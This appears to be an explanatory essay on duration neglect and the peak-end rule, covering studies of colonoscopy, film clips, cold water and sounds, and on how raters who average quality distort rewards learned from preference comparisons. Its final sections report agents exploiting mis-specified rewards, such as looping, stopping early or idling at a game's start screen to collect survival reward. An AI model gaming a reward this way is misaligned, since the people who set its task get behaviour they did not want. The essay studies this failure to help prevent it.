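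Medical staff have judged episodes that are more like a video clip. Redelmeier and Kahneman asked 101 patients to rate their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour. Afterwards the physician and the nurse each judged the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the ratings. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that their judgments followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration. The patients' own evaluations showed the same pattern, straight afterwards and a month later. The version of the study published in 1996 also covered lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Those treatments ran from 18 to 51 minutes, but Ariely and Loewenstein report that duration again had no significant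 correlation with patients' evaluations.

The range of durations is a strength of this study, but nobody assigned them at random. A colonoscopy may take longer because it is difficult or the physician is going gently, and either could change how it feels. Liersch and McKenzie add that researchers have disputed the peak-end findings from colonoscopy because most of the patients were under the influence of anaesthesia. The lack of a significant correlation also doesn't establish that the correlation is zero, since with 101 patients any correlation below about .2 would fail the usual significance test.

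### Watching a film, then rating it

Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled how long the clips lasted in their film experiments. They chose six pleasant clips (such as penguins diving off a glacier) and six unpleasant ones (such as a medical film of an amputation). The clips had no plot, and their content stayed much the same throughout. The full versions lasted 64 to 125 seconds, and the short versions were roughly the first third of each.

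In Study 1, 32 students each saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one. While watching, they moved a slider between −7 and 7 to show how they felt. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show their overall pleasure or discomfort. Tripling the length raised the average mark from 50 to 53 for pleasant clips, a difference that chance could explain, and from 55 to 65 for unpleasant ones.

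Fredrickson and Kahneman also computed correlations within each viewer's data and averaged them:

| Correlation with overall evaluation | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak plus end | .78 | .69 |
| Duration | .13 | .25 |
| Duration, controlling for peak plus end | .06 | −.02 |

The drop from .25 to −.02 occurred because unpleasant films became harder to bear as they ran longer. The worst moment averaged −3.3 in the short versions and −4.6 in the long ones. Length explained nothing further once the analysis accounted for how bad the worst and last moments felt.

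Two of the pleasant clips scored lower in their longer versions. Waves breaking on a beach scored 51 at 29 seconds and 45 at 100 seconds, although viewers' average feelings stayed positive throughout. The score for a film of a puppy fell from 34 to 30. A sum of momentary feelings would have risen in both cases. However, each score averages only 16 viewers, and different people saw the short and long versions.

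The viewers had noticed the difference in length, though they underestimated it. At the end of the session they estimated that the long versions had lasted about twice as long as the short ones, when they had actually lasted three times as long. Even using the estimated times, a viewer who added up feelings over time would have given the long versions far higher marks.

The near-zero correlations are less conclusive than they look. Each viewer's correlation is based on six clips, and Fredrickson and Kahneman advise caution. Controlling for the peak may also remove part of a real effect of length, since longer clips tend to have more extreme peaks. Fredrickson and Kahneman put more trust in the overall pattern for the unpleasant clips, where duration correlated more strongly with the worst moment (.41) than with the final evaluation (.26). Under temporal integration, duration should correlate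 more strongly with the final evaluation, because the evaluation would reflect both the worse feelings and the extra time.

Ratings on a bounded line can also make people look less sensitive to length than they are. The short amputation film scored 71 out of 100 and the long version scored 82. A viewer who gave the short film 71 could not have rated the long one three times as bad.

Study 2 used rankings, which have no such ceiling. Another 96 students watched the same clips without the slider and then advised the researchers on which ones to put on a videotape for future viewers. They ranked eight unpleasant clips to minimise the tape's overall unpleasantness "for most people", and eight pleasant ones to maximise its overall pleasantness. This task gave students a strong reason to add up each clip's effect over time, since 75 seconds of amputation contribute more to a tape than 25 seconds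 do.

Half the students knew about the ranking task before they watched. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between duration and rank was .24 among them and .12 among those who learned of the task only afterwards, but this difference was not statistically significant. For pleasant clips, the correlations were .06 and .11, respectively. Even the students who learned of the task afterwards, and so relied on memory, ranked the long unpleasant clips slightly but significantly worse than the short ones. Without slider ratings, we cannot tell whether this came from the length itself or from the way discomfort built up.

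Fredrickson and Kahneman consider the uninformed condition more realistic, because people seldom go through life preparing to evaluate it. But the informed condition is the better guide for reward learning, because a person who labels clips knows the question before watching them. In that condition, length had about as much effect as in Study 1.

Physical pain of constant intensity gives a result closer to that of the steady cup clips. As Ariely and Loewenstein summarise it, an experiment by Ariely (1998) applied heat or finger pressure to volunteers for different lengths of time. Duration did not affect the ratings when the intensity stayed constant, but it did when the intensity rose or fell substantially. A rule based only on the peak and the end would not predict that effect.

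### Choosing the longer trial

Ratings don't show what people would do if they had to live with their judgment. Kahneman and colleagues tested this by giving people a real choice based on the reversal between 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial, and some minutes after the second, each chose which of the two to repeat.

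The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute of pain, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose it. In a second run without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 (65%) chose the long trial, though this result would not quite be significant on its own.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake and a violation of temporal monotonicity. But Ariely and Loewenstein's warning about 2-5-8-4 applies here too. The students may have taken duration into account, disliking the extra 30 seconds but liking the milder ending more.

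The students' own ratings suggest how much more discomfort the long trial involved. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was 8.3 after 60 seconds of the long trial and fell by 2.7 over the final 30 seconds. If the fall was steady, those 30 seconds added as much discomfort as 25 seconds at the earlier level. A student who added up discomfort would choose the long trial only if the gentler ending mattered more to them than this extra discomfort. That preference would be strong but not absurd, and the main result cannot rule it out.

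Eleven of the students provide a better test. They reported a drop of one point or less as the water warmed, so for them the long trial differed mainly in length. A rater who used the sum plus the final slope would have little reason to choose it. Five of the eleven chose it anyway, about what one would expect if length did not matter. Among the 21 who felt clear relief, 17 chose it. But with only eleven people, the true share who would pick the long trial could plausibly be between about 20% and 70%.

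Some students may not have known which trial was longer. Of the 32, only 17 correctly identified the longer trial, nine reported no difference, and six said the long trial was the shorter one. Kahneman and colleagues stress that the answers were correct on average and barely correlated with the choices (.16), whereas judgments of overall discomfort correlated strongly with them (.80). They conclude that people had the information and did not use it. But nearly half the students may have misperceived or misremembered the length. Someone comparing two clips with visible running times would not have that difficulty.

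A later colonoscopy study has the same ambiguity. Ariely and Loewenstein report that researchers randomly assigned some patients to have the instrument left in place for about a minute after the examination was complete. These patients rated the whole procedure more favorably. Random assignment makes this good evidence that a milder ending helps, but the extra minute changed both the ending and the duration.

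Ariely and Loewenstein argue that a test of neglect must vary duration systematically and compare its effect with those of features such as the peak, the end, the slope and the average intensity. Varey and Kahneman's lists meet this standard well. The film clips meet it only fairly well, because feelings drifted as the films went on. The cold-water experiment was not designed to meet it, and its 69% result is better evidence about endings than about length.

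### Pooled effects

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on how people evaluate past experiences. The pooled correlation between peak-end scores and overall evaluations was .581 (95% confidence interval .487 to .661), while the pooled effect of duration was "essentially nil". An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), drew on 85 studies with a peak effect and 95 with an end effect. It found .57 for peak and end and again almost nothing for duration. The two analyses come from the same project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

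A correlation of .581 accounts for about a third of the variance, far less than the 94% in the discomfort reports. Those reports were tidy series of numbers, and averaging over readers had removed individual differences.

Alaybek and colleagues also found that the peak-end score predicted evaluations only about as well as the plain average of all the moments, which fits the individual-level results of Liersch and McKenzie. The finding about duration is therefore better supported than the claim that the peak and the end drive the evaluation. Someone modelling human raters could reasonably start from the average and treat peaks and endings as possible corrections.

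Later work has cast further doubt on the special role of peaks and endings. In *Questioning the End Effect*, Tully and Meyvis (2016) reproduced apparent end effects but traced them to other processes, and concluded that people do not give endings extra weight simply because they come last. Scharbert and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence from outside the laboratory as mixed. Some studies of everyday well-being find only peak effects or only end effects, and others find neither after controlling for the mean. In their own data, the effects depended on whether participants made a global or a more specific judgment.

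The last moments of an experience may also strongly affect how people judge it only if they see those moments as a real ending. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, pairs of new acquaintances talked in three half-hour sessions. People's feelings during the third conversation closely matched their overall view of the relationship if they thought that conversation was their last, but not if they expected to meet again. When a program cuts a trajectory segment out of a longer run, the segment's last frame isn't a real ending, so it may affect judgments less than the last moment of a film or a medical procedure.

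A pooled average effect near zero can hide a substantial effect of duration in some kinds of episode, and Schreiber and Kahneman found such an effect with unpleasant sounds. Kahneman and colleagues also thought duration was likely to matter when an episode lasts far longer or shorter than people expect.

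## When duration counts: comparison, choice and attention

Duration had a substantial effect in Schreiber and Kahneman's experiments with unpleasant sounds. According to Ariely and Loewenstein's summary, the effect was additive and remained after controlling for each sound's highest and final intensity. Schreiber and Kahneman suggested that duration stood out because everyone heard many sounds of varying length, but they did not test this directly. If they were right, some of the near-zero effects of duration in other experiments reflect how researchers collected the judgments, and the weight people give to duration could change with the task.

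### Four ways to judge the same sound

Ariely and Loewenstein tested whether the task affects how much weight people give to duration. They expected people to give duration more weight when making a decision about an episode than when rating it, and more weight when comparing it with another episode than when judging it alone. They ran four experiments, one for each combination of these conditions, using the same 27 sounds.

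All the sounds resembled a high-pitched scream. Five versions each stayed at a constant intensity, from level 1 to level 5, and the other four rose, fell, rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. Each version came in lengths of 10, 15 and 22.5 seconds. Annoying sounds suited the purpose because people hardly get used to them, whereas the unpleasant film clips had become harder to bear as they went on. Every participant heard all 27 sounds, one at a time and in random order.

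In the separate-rating experiment, participants answered "Overall, how annoying was it?" on a scale from 0 to 100. In the price experiment, they named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again. They believed that a computer would later draw a random price for each sound and, if it exceeded theirs, pay them and replay the sound. This gave them a reason to answer honestly.

The other two experiments gave participants a standard for comparison, a steady 15-second sound of middle intensity. In the comparative-rating experiment, they first heard the standard eight times, then rated each new sound against it, with 50 meaning equally annoying. In the choice experiment, they decided after each new sound which they would rather hear again, that sound or the standard, and indicated how sure they were.

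The table gives the average standardised weight of each feature, which is how many standard deviations a participant's evaluation changes when the feature changes by one standard deviation.

| Task | Duration | Peak | End | Mean intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | .122 | .437 | .394 | .703 |
| Price | .334 | .416 | .206 | .538 |
| Comparative rating | .266 | .494 | .299 | .687 |
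| Choice | .304 | .357 | .345 | .640 |

The weights on mean intensity come from a second analysis, which used the mean and the final slope instead of the peak and the end. The duration weights were the same in both analyses.

In separate ratings, duration had less than a third of the weight of either the peak or the end. In the other three tasks, its weight was similar to theirs. Making a decision and having a standard each increased the weight of duration, but combining them did not increase it further. Duration alone explained about 3% of the variance in separate ratings and between 9% and 13% in the other tasks.

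Duration still counted for less than it would if people had added up the annoyance of each second. If the five intensity levels stood for 1 to 5 units of annoyance per second, adding them up would give duration about 0.9 times the weight of mean intensity. The actual ratio was 0.17 in separate ratings and between 0.39 and 0.62 in the other tasks. In the score $n^a\,\bar r$, these ratios correspond to an exponent $a$ of roughly 0.2 for separate ratings and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the other tasks, compared with 1 for a full sum.

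These exponents are rough, because nobody knows what intensity would have caused no annoyance. If even the quietest sound was quite annoying, the exponents would all be lower. The analysis also gave duration a single weight across all intensities, so it cannot show whether extra seconds mattered more when the sound was louder.

Duke students did the separate ratings and the choices, while MIT students did the other two tasks, so some of the differences in results across the four experiments could come from differences between the two groups of students. The contrast between separate ratings (.122) and choices (.304) avoids this problem.

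The choice experiment may even have understated how much participants cared about duration. Suppose someone dislikes the 15-second version of a sound more than the 10-second version, but dislikes the standard more than either. They will choose the new sound both times, so we can't tell from their choices that they preferred the shorter version. As this would predict, duration affected choices most when the new sound was about as unpleasant as the standard. The same would probably be true of robot clips. If the robot spills the cup in only one clip, nearly everyone will prefer the other, so length can change many choices only when the clips are otherwise close in quality.

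Ariely's earlier experiment on pain found an effect of duration only when the intensity changed. The pattern was weaker for sounds. Duration mattered more for changing sounds than for steady ones in three of the tasks, but the difference was not significant in the choice experiment. People who give a steady 20-second clip and a steady 10-second clip the same rating might therefore still care about length when choosing between them.

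### Why people leave duration out

Ariely and Loewenstein's first explanation concerns what people think they are being asked. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversational norms, which holds that people try to make their answers relevant to the purpose of the conversation. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, they probably want to know whether to go themselves. If each day was only slightly better than average, calling the trip "wonderful" because it lasted two weeks would mislead them, because they can decide how long to stay and need to know how good a typical day is.

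People have a similar reason to leave duration out of what they remember. Someone deciding whether to repeat an experience often knows or can choose how long it will last next time. A memory of its average quality is then more useful than a memory of the total, which they would have to adjust for the old duration before applying it to the new one. Ordinary rating scales also become unworkable if ratings are totals over time. Ariely and Loewenstein calculate that someone who expects to live to 90, and reserves a rating of 100 for a lifetime of perfect days, could give a single perfect day only about 0.003.

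One objection is that many experimenters explicitly asked for an overall or total amount. Ariely and Loewenstein respond that "total pain" may be an unfamiliar idea, much like the total volume of a rock concert. They asked 30 participants whether they would have answered differently if the question had said "Total" instead of "Overall", and 28 said no. People may be poor at predicting their own responses, but their answers suggest that changing one word would not make raters add up their experience over time.

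Another explanation is evaluability, or how easily people can judge a feature on its own. In an experiment by Hsee, people said how much they would pay one or both of two job candidates, one with better grades and the other with more experience in a programming language. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced programmer, but when people saw only one, the candidate with better grades got higher offers. Few people know how much programming experience is a lot, but a comparison makes the difference clear. Similarly, someone who hears a single sound may not know whether 15 seconds is long.

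People may also judge an episode against others like it, which psychologists call norming. A commuter, for example, compares this morning's drive with other commutes rather than with a drive across the country. If people judge long episodes against other long ones and short episodes against other short ones, duration will have little effect on their ratings, even if they would care about it when choosing. Norming is less likely when episodes differ only in length.

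The comparative-rating experiment cannot separate evaluability from norming, because the standard sound both made durations easier to judge and gave everyone the same reference point. Participants gave duration the most weight in the price experiment, which had no standard, so comparison is not necessary for duration to count. Ariely and Loewenstein attribute this result to participants making a decision. Alternatively, requesting payment may have made them think of being paid by time, as in many jobs.

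Attention can also make people give duration more weight, even when the purpose of the judgment stays the same. Ariely and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Rinot and Zakay in which people rated how annoying sounds were. Those who also had to estimate how long each sound lasted gave ratings that were more sensitive to duration. Repetition might work in the same way, since studies that used one trial or a few found almost complete neglect, while those with many trials found more sensitivity. People need no such prompting for experiences they naturally describe by how long they last. For example, asking someone how bad the wait was at the supermarket mostly means asking how long it was.

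### Does varying the length guarantee an effect?

Kahneman disagreed with parts of this account and wrote a comment, and Ariely and Loewenstein wrote a response. The three then worried that separate articles would exaggerate their differences, so they combined their views in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000).

All three agreed that people pay attention to duration when they choose between future experiences of known length, such as five days on a cruise in first class and two weeks in tourist class. They also agreed that, after an experience, a feeling about its quality comes to mind at once, while a judgment that includes duration takes more work. And they accepted that choosing the longer cold-water trial does not by itself show duration neglect.

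Kahneman objected mainly to the design, in which each participant heard every sound at all three lengths. Varying a feature for the same person draws attention to it and suggests that the experimenter expects it to matter. Kahneman saw duration neglect as part of a broader tendency to judge a set by a typical member and overlook its size. People who judge an ecological disaster, for example, may give little weight to the number of animals that die. He argued that complete neglect of size appears only when each person sees a single size, and that showing everyone several sizes always produces some effect of size. "Life, however, is not structured as a factorial design," he wrote, meaning that people rarely meet every combination of quality and length and usually evaluate events one at a time.

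Ariely and Loewenstein replied that earlier experiments of the same kind had found much weaker effects. They had also varied the intensity and pattern of the sounds, so participants' attention was not directed to duration alone. In their view, everyday life contains many repeated trade-offs between duration and other things, as when people choose a route home or decide when to go to the supermarket.

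Their best reply is that all four experiments used the same sounds and the same general procedure. Kahneman's objection is a reason to distrust the size of the weights, but it does not explain why duration had a weight of .122 in separate ratings and about .3 in the other tasks. He also doubted that the data clearly supported a special role for choice, and the table partly supports this doubt. Among participants who had a standard, those who chose gave duration only slightly more weight (.304) than those who rated (.266).

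The objection matters less for reward learning than for everyday life. People who label clips often make hundreds of judgments in a row, so a dataset with clips of many lengths would expose them to the same kind of variation that Ariely and Loewenstein's participants experienced. Even if the experiments exaggerate how much people normally care about duration, they may still indicate roughly how much these raters would care.

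Kahneman, Ariely and Loewenstein disagreed about whether anyone had shown complete duration neglect in choices. Kahneman counted the ranking task of Fredrickson and Kahneman as a choice. Ariely and Loewenstein thought the students might have ignored length in their rankings because they expected the researchers to decide how long each clip would be on the final tape. Kahneman called this a strained reading of the instructions. His argument seems stronger, since the students did not know that the clips existed in other lengths.

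His other example was a previously unpublished result from the colonoscopy study. About a month after the procedure, patients said whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray if they needed a test in future. The correlation between their answers and the length of their own colonoscopy was .01. But the choice was hypothetical, and probably few patients knew what the X-ray would be like. Some of the drugs given during the procedure can distort the sense of time. Even the peak and end of their pain explained less than 4% of the variation in these answers, so the question was a poor test of whether anything about the procedure mattered.

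More recent evidence suggests that people can neglect duration in decisions about the future too. *The Hedonics of Debt* (Shin, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on people's willingness to accept loans with different payment schedules. Participants showed duration neglect and gave too much weight to the final payment. They also focused heavily on the monthly or average payment, much as an averaging rater would. People may therefore neglect duration even when making decisions about sums of money that are easy to add up.

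### Choosing between sequences with known totals

Payment sequences are closer to the problem in reward learning, because the experimenter knows the value of each payment and can calculate which sequence has the larger sum. In *The retrospective evaluation of payment sequences*, Langer, Sarin and Weber (2000) had people choose between sequences in two situations. In one, where people simply received the payments, they mostly chose the sequence with the highest total, and no other feature had a systematic effect on their choices.

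In the other situation, where the payments depended on effort and performance in strenuous tasks, people showed strong duration neglect and a weaker effect of the final payments. The number of especially large losses also had a strong influence, and people often failed to choose the sequence with the highest total. They could evidently choose by the total in simple conditions, but no longer did so when the payments were tied to demanding work. Effort may have left them less attention for keeping track of the total, or they may have judged the experience of doing well or badly instead.

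Someone who labels clips of a robot is like the people who simply received payments, because the robot does the work. But the clips don't come with amounts, so the rater has to judge how good each moment is as well as combine the moments. A finding that people can add payments therefore does not establish that they add the quality of behaviour.

Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, made the adding harder by showing coins too quickly to count. Participants first bid on 120 virtual coins of different sizes in an auction, to estimate what each coin was worth to them. In the main experiment, they watched two sequences of up to 19 coins, one after the other, at about three coins per second, and chose which sequence to keep. The longer sequence contained all the coins in the shorter one plus others, but the average coin value was the same.

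Because the averages were equal, the experiment can help distinguish summing from averaging. When the coins showed no upward or downward trend, participants chose the longer sequence 79% of the time. Someone who only averaged would have chosen it half the time. Only eight people took part in this comparison, but the difference from 50% was statistically significant.

Trends also had a strong effect. When both sequences were equally long, the same participants chose the rising one 78% of the time. When choosing between a long falling sequence and a short rising one, they chose the long one only 57% of the time, a difference from 50% that chance could explain. They seem to have balanced length against trend, although this last result alone could be mistaken for evidence that they ignored length.

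A larger group of 32 participants saw rising and falling sequences in all combinations of long and short. They chose the less valuable sequence 29% of the time when it had the better trend and 13% of the time when the more valuable one did, an average of 21%. Length therefore mattered a good deal even when participants saw the sequences one after the other and had to remember the first.

Vestergaard and Schultz explained these choices with leaky integration, a form of the recency-weighted sum in which earlier values gradually fade. Of the models compared, it fitted the group best and was the best fit for 13 of the 32 participants, more than any other model. For eight participants, the estimated fading was zero, so they added up the coins at their full value. For the others, the average time constant was 12.2 seconds, the time it takes a value to fade to about 37% of its original weight.

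With that time constant, 2 seconds of steady quality would count 1.92 times as much as 1 second, close to the 2 times that a full sum would give. But 20 seconds would count only 1.44 times as much as 10, and 40 seconds 1.72 times as much as 10. The summed-return model might therefore work well for the 1- to 2-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used and poorly for longer ones. This is a large extrapolation, since the coin sequences lasted less than 7 seconds.

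The model also differs from the summed-return model in how it turns two totals into a choice. Vestergaard and Schultz used the logarithm of the ratio between the totals, whereas the usual reward-learning formula uses the difference. With the ratio, choosing between two coins and one is as easy as choosing between twenty and ten, if the coins are equally valuable and their value doesn't fade. Under the usual formula, the second choice is much easier because the difference is ten times as large. Someone could therefore add up every step correctly and still not choose as the summed-return model predicts.

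In some respects, the coin experiments created the conditions most likely to make people add up values. Participants knew they would be paid according to value, and their instructions described the sequences as "pots of money". A pot of money suggests a total, and every extra coin is clearly good. Raters who watch a robot carry a cup may see nothing similar to add up.

### What to expect from pairs of clips

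None of these experiments asked people to compare clips of an agent, so any prediction about such comparisons is an inference. People should give duration more weight when they see two clips side by side than when they rate each clip alone, because one clip visibly ends before the other and they do not need to know what length is normal. The effect should be greatest when the clips show the same task at similar quality, since length is then the most noticeable difference.

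Asking people how well the agent behaved should make duration matter less because, like the question about the Grand Canyon, it invites a judgment of typical quality. Someone judging which robot carries the cup more skilfully has little reason to consider how long each episode lasts. Asking which of the two episodes people would rather have happen should make duration matter more, because that question is closer to a decision about the future.

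It is harder to predict how these influences combine. In the comparative-rating experiment, people rated how annoying a sound was, and duration still had a weight of .266. People making comparisons may therefore give duration some weight even when the question is about quality. But a longer annoying sound is easily seen as more annoying, whereas carrying a cup for longer does not obviously make a robot more skilful, so the question could have a larger effect for clips.

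With the sounds and coins, people agree that more of an annoying noise is worse and that more money is better. With the cup clips, the better length depends on the robot's job, so raters who notice the difference may choose in opposite directions. Many such raters together could choose the longer clip about half the time, just as they would if they all ignored length.

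## How the mismatch distorts a learned reward

If people judge clips by their average quality while a program assumes they judge by the total, the fitted reward can still rank good steps above bad ones. The main error is in where zero falls, and an agent that can choose when to stop will therefore stop at the wrong time. The small worked example that follows shows how, using numbers calculated for illustration rather than taken from published results.

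### A rater who ignores length

A robot can be in a better state, G, or a worse one, B. In the cup example, G could be steady carrying and B wobbling. Each clip shows one state for 10 or 20 steps, so there are four different clips and six possible pairs.

An averaging rater considers only a clip's state, not its length. Given a G clip and a B clip, the rater chooses G with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. Given two clips of the same state, the rater chooses each half the time.

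The program assumes summed return and fits one step reward for each state, $g$ and $b$. It minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how poorly a model's probabilities match the observed choices. If the rater chooses the first clip of pair $k$ with probability $p_k$ and the model predicts $q_k$, the cross-entropy is

$$L(g,b) = -\sum_{k=1}^{6} \big[\,p_k \log q_k + (1-p_k)\log(1-q_k)\,\big]$$

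No choice of $g$ and $b$ fits all six pairs. The two G clips tie only if $g$ is zero, and the two B clips tie only if $b$ is zero, but with both at zero the model could not rank G above B. The best fit is about $g = 0.058$ and $b = -0.058$.

| First clip against second | Log-odds in the model | Rater chooses first | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| G for 20 steps, G for 10 | $10g$ | 50% | 64% |
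| B for 20 steps, B for 10 | $10b$ | 50% | 36% |
| G for 10 steps, B for 10 | $10g - 10b$ | 88% | 76% |
| G for 10 steps, B for 20 | $10g - 20b$ | 88% | 85% |
| G for 20 steps, B for 10 | $20g - 10b$ | 88% | 85% |
| G for 20 steps, B for 20 | $20g - 20b$ | 88% | 91% |

In all four pairs where the rater has a preference, the model also ranks the preferred clip higher. A developer who measured only how often the model agreed with the rater's usual choice would therefore miss these errors.

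To see why zero falls halfway between the states, write $g = m + x$ and $b = m - x$, so that $m$ is a constant in every step's reward. For a G clip of $n_G$ steps against a B clip of $n_B$ steps, the modelled log-odds are

$$m\,(n_G - n_B) + x\,(n_G + n_B)$$

A positive $m$ makes the model favour longer clips, and a negative $m$ makes it favour shorter ones. The rater has no preference for either length, and each state appears in the longer clip equally often, so the best fit has $m = 0$, whatever an average step is worth to the rater.

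### Stopping early and lingering

Now suppose the rater's log-odds equal the difference in mean quality per step, and consider two people with different values. The first wants the robot to hold a hot cup while they have no free hand. Steady holding is worth +3 per step to them and wobbly holding +1, since even wobbling is better than putting the cup on the floor. The second wants the robot to deliver the cup to a table, so every step is a delay, worth −1 if steady and −3 if wobbly.

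The difference between the states is 2 for both people, so their labels are identical. The program fits +0.058 and −0.058 in both cases. If the robot can either end the episode, for a reward of zero, or stay in its current state for ten more steps, the fitted reward leads it to the wrong decision for each person:

| Person and current state | True value of ten more steps | Fitted value | What the agent learns to do |
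|---|---|---|---|
| First person, wobbling | +10 | −0.58 | End the episode |
| Second person, steady | −10 | +0.58 | Carry on |

With the reward learned from the first person, the robot puts the cup down once carrying it further would bring nothing better than wobbling. With the reward learned from the second, it keeps carrying the cup past the table. It doesn't stop after ten steps, because the learned reward for the next ten is just as high. In an episode limited to 1,000 steps, it would continue to the end, lowering the true return by 1,000.

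A rater who adds up the values of the steps would give different labels in the two cases. With the values scaled down to +0.3 and +0.1, this rater would choose 20 steps of wobbling over 10 steps of it 73% of the time. With −0.1 and −0.3, the rater would choose the 20 steps 5% of the time.

Mistakes of this kind occur in practice, although the known cases have causes other than duration neglect. For instance, Knox and colleagues report that without their partial remedy, the summed-return model, trained on segments of equal length, did "catastrophically poorly" in grid tasks with variable episode lengths. This happened with both simulated and human raters.

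The best-documented cases come from adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert, two common rewards are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. After an episode ends, the agent receives zero reward, usually because nobody has specified anything else.

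*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses an example with three states to show how the always-positive reward can favor looping. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent goes to the second state, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's route. In the paper's calculation, the expert's two steps earn about 0.30 and 0.48, while the step back earns close to zero because the expert never takes it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's route scores 0.77 and the loop scores 1.06. The agent therefore does better by looping, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as one the expert would not take.

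They also tested a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling, an agent trained with the resulting constant reward scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without seeing any demonstrations. On two robot-arm tasks that had to be finished quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 expert demonstrations. A constant reward per step can therefore make a system appear skilled at one task and fail at another, even when it has learned the expert's behavior equally well in both.

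*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. It argues that a reward function that can take either sign is unbiased and can learn to overcome both. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that such a reward still led agents to end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent gains by stopping early. In the G and B example, both fitted rewards could also take either sign, but zero was still in the wrong place because the labels didn't indicate where it belonged.

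*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learners, includes two tests based on this choice. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of a well-known adversarial method matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation showed the opposite pattern. Anyone who ran only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one implementation.

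A program trained only on an averaging rater's labels could not pass both tests. Every clip has a mean reward of +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the rater would be indifferent between all clips within each test. The two sets of labels would be statistically identical, so the program could not learn to continue in one test and stop in the other. Freire and colleagues tested the method of Christiano and colleagues, but they generated its comparisons from the true reward. These simulated raters count every step, so the experiments could not show what happens when human raters do not count every step.

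### When better clips are also longer

In the six-pair example, G was the longer clip as often as B. Real data are rarely so balanced, because good behaviour often changes how long an episode lasts. A robot that walks well stays upright longer, and one that delivers a cup well finishes sooner.

Suppose every pair compares 20 steps of G with 10 steps of B. The averaging rater still has log-odds of 2 for G, so the fitted rewards must satisfy $20g - 10b = 2$. One solution is $g = b = 0.2$, which treats the two states as equally good but fits every label perfectly because the longer clip is always the better one. If G is always the shorter clip, the equation becomes $10g - 20b = 2$, and $g = b = -0.2$ fits just as well. The rater's opinion of the states is the same in both cases, but an agent trained on the first reward would prolong every episode, while one trained on the second would end each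 episode as soon as it could.

Other solutions fit equally well, and which one the program finds depends on how it was built. A penalty on the squared size of the rewards would select $g = 0.08$ and $b = -0.04$ when G is longer, and $g = 0.04$ and $b = -0.08$ when it is shorter. Both solutions at least rank the states correctly. A neural network that works from video may not, because if it has trouble distinguishing a steady cup from a wobbling one, it can easily fit the data by giving every frame the same reward.

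Adding a few pairs of another kind removes the ambiguity in this example but does not put the learned reward's zero point where the rater would want it. Each row below has an exact fit and uses the same averaging rater.

| Pairs in the data | $g$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| G for 20 against B for 10, and G for 10 against B for 20 | 0.067 | −0.067 |
| G for 20 against B for 10, and G for 10 against B for 10 | 0 | −0.2 |
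| G for 10 against B for 20, and G for 10 against B for 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the second row, an agent in state G is indifferent between stopping and continuing, while in the third it prefers to continue for as long as possible. Whoever chose the clip lengths determined which preference the agent has, probably without realizing it.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which copies a demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random behaviour to the copy, and fits summed rewards on the assumption that noisier play is worse. Since players of many Atari games try to stay alive, D-REX might have learned only a bonus for survival. To check, the researchers trained other agents with a reward of +1 for every step, so that total reward depended only on how long the agent played.

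These agents did surprisingly well in several games. In Beam Rider they averaged 5,584 points, compared with 7,220 for D-REX and 1,524 for the demonstrator. In Q*bert they averaged 17,074, compared with 22,544 for D-REX and 770 for the demonstrator. In Pong they beat D-REX. But they scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where a player can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX scored 248 and 801 in those two games, so it had learned more than a survival bonus. An evaluation that used only games like Beam Rider would have made a reward model that had learned only to reward length look fairly good.

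The zero point of D-REX's learned reward was also a problem. Agents often received a small reward for merely staying alive, and some sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. To fix this, the researchers added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. They acknowledged that this put some of their own knowledge of the task into the reward.

One likely contributor is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. D-REX applied it to the learned reward, so even the worst step earned a positive reward. This amounts to setting the reward's zero point below every state. It suits games in which survival is good, but it would work very badly for a robot that should finish quickly, because each extra step would add reward.

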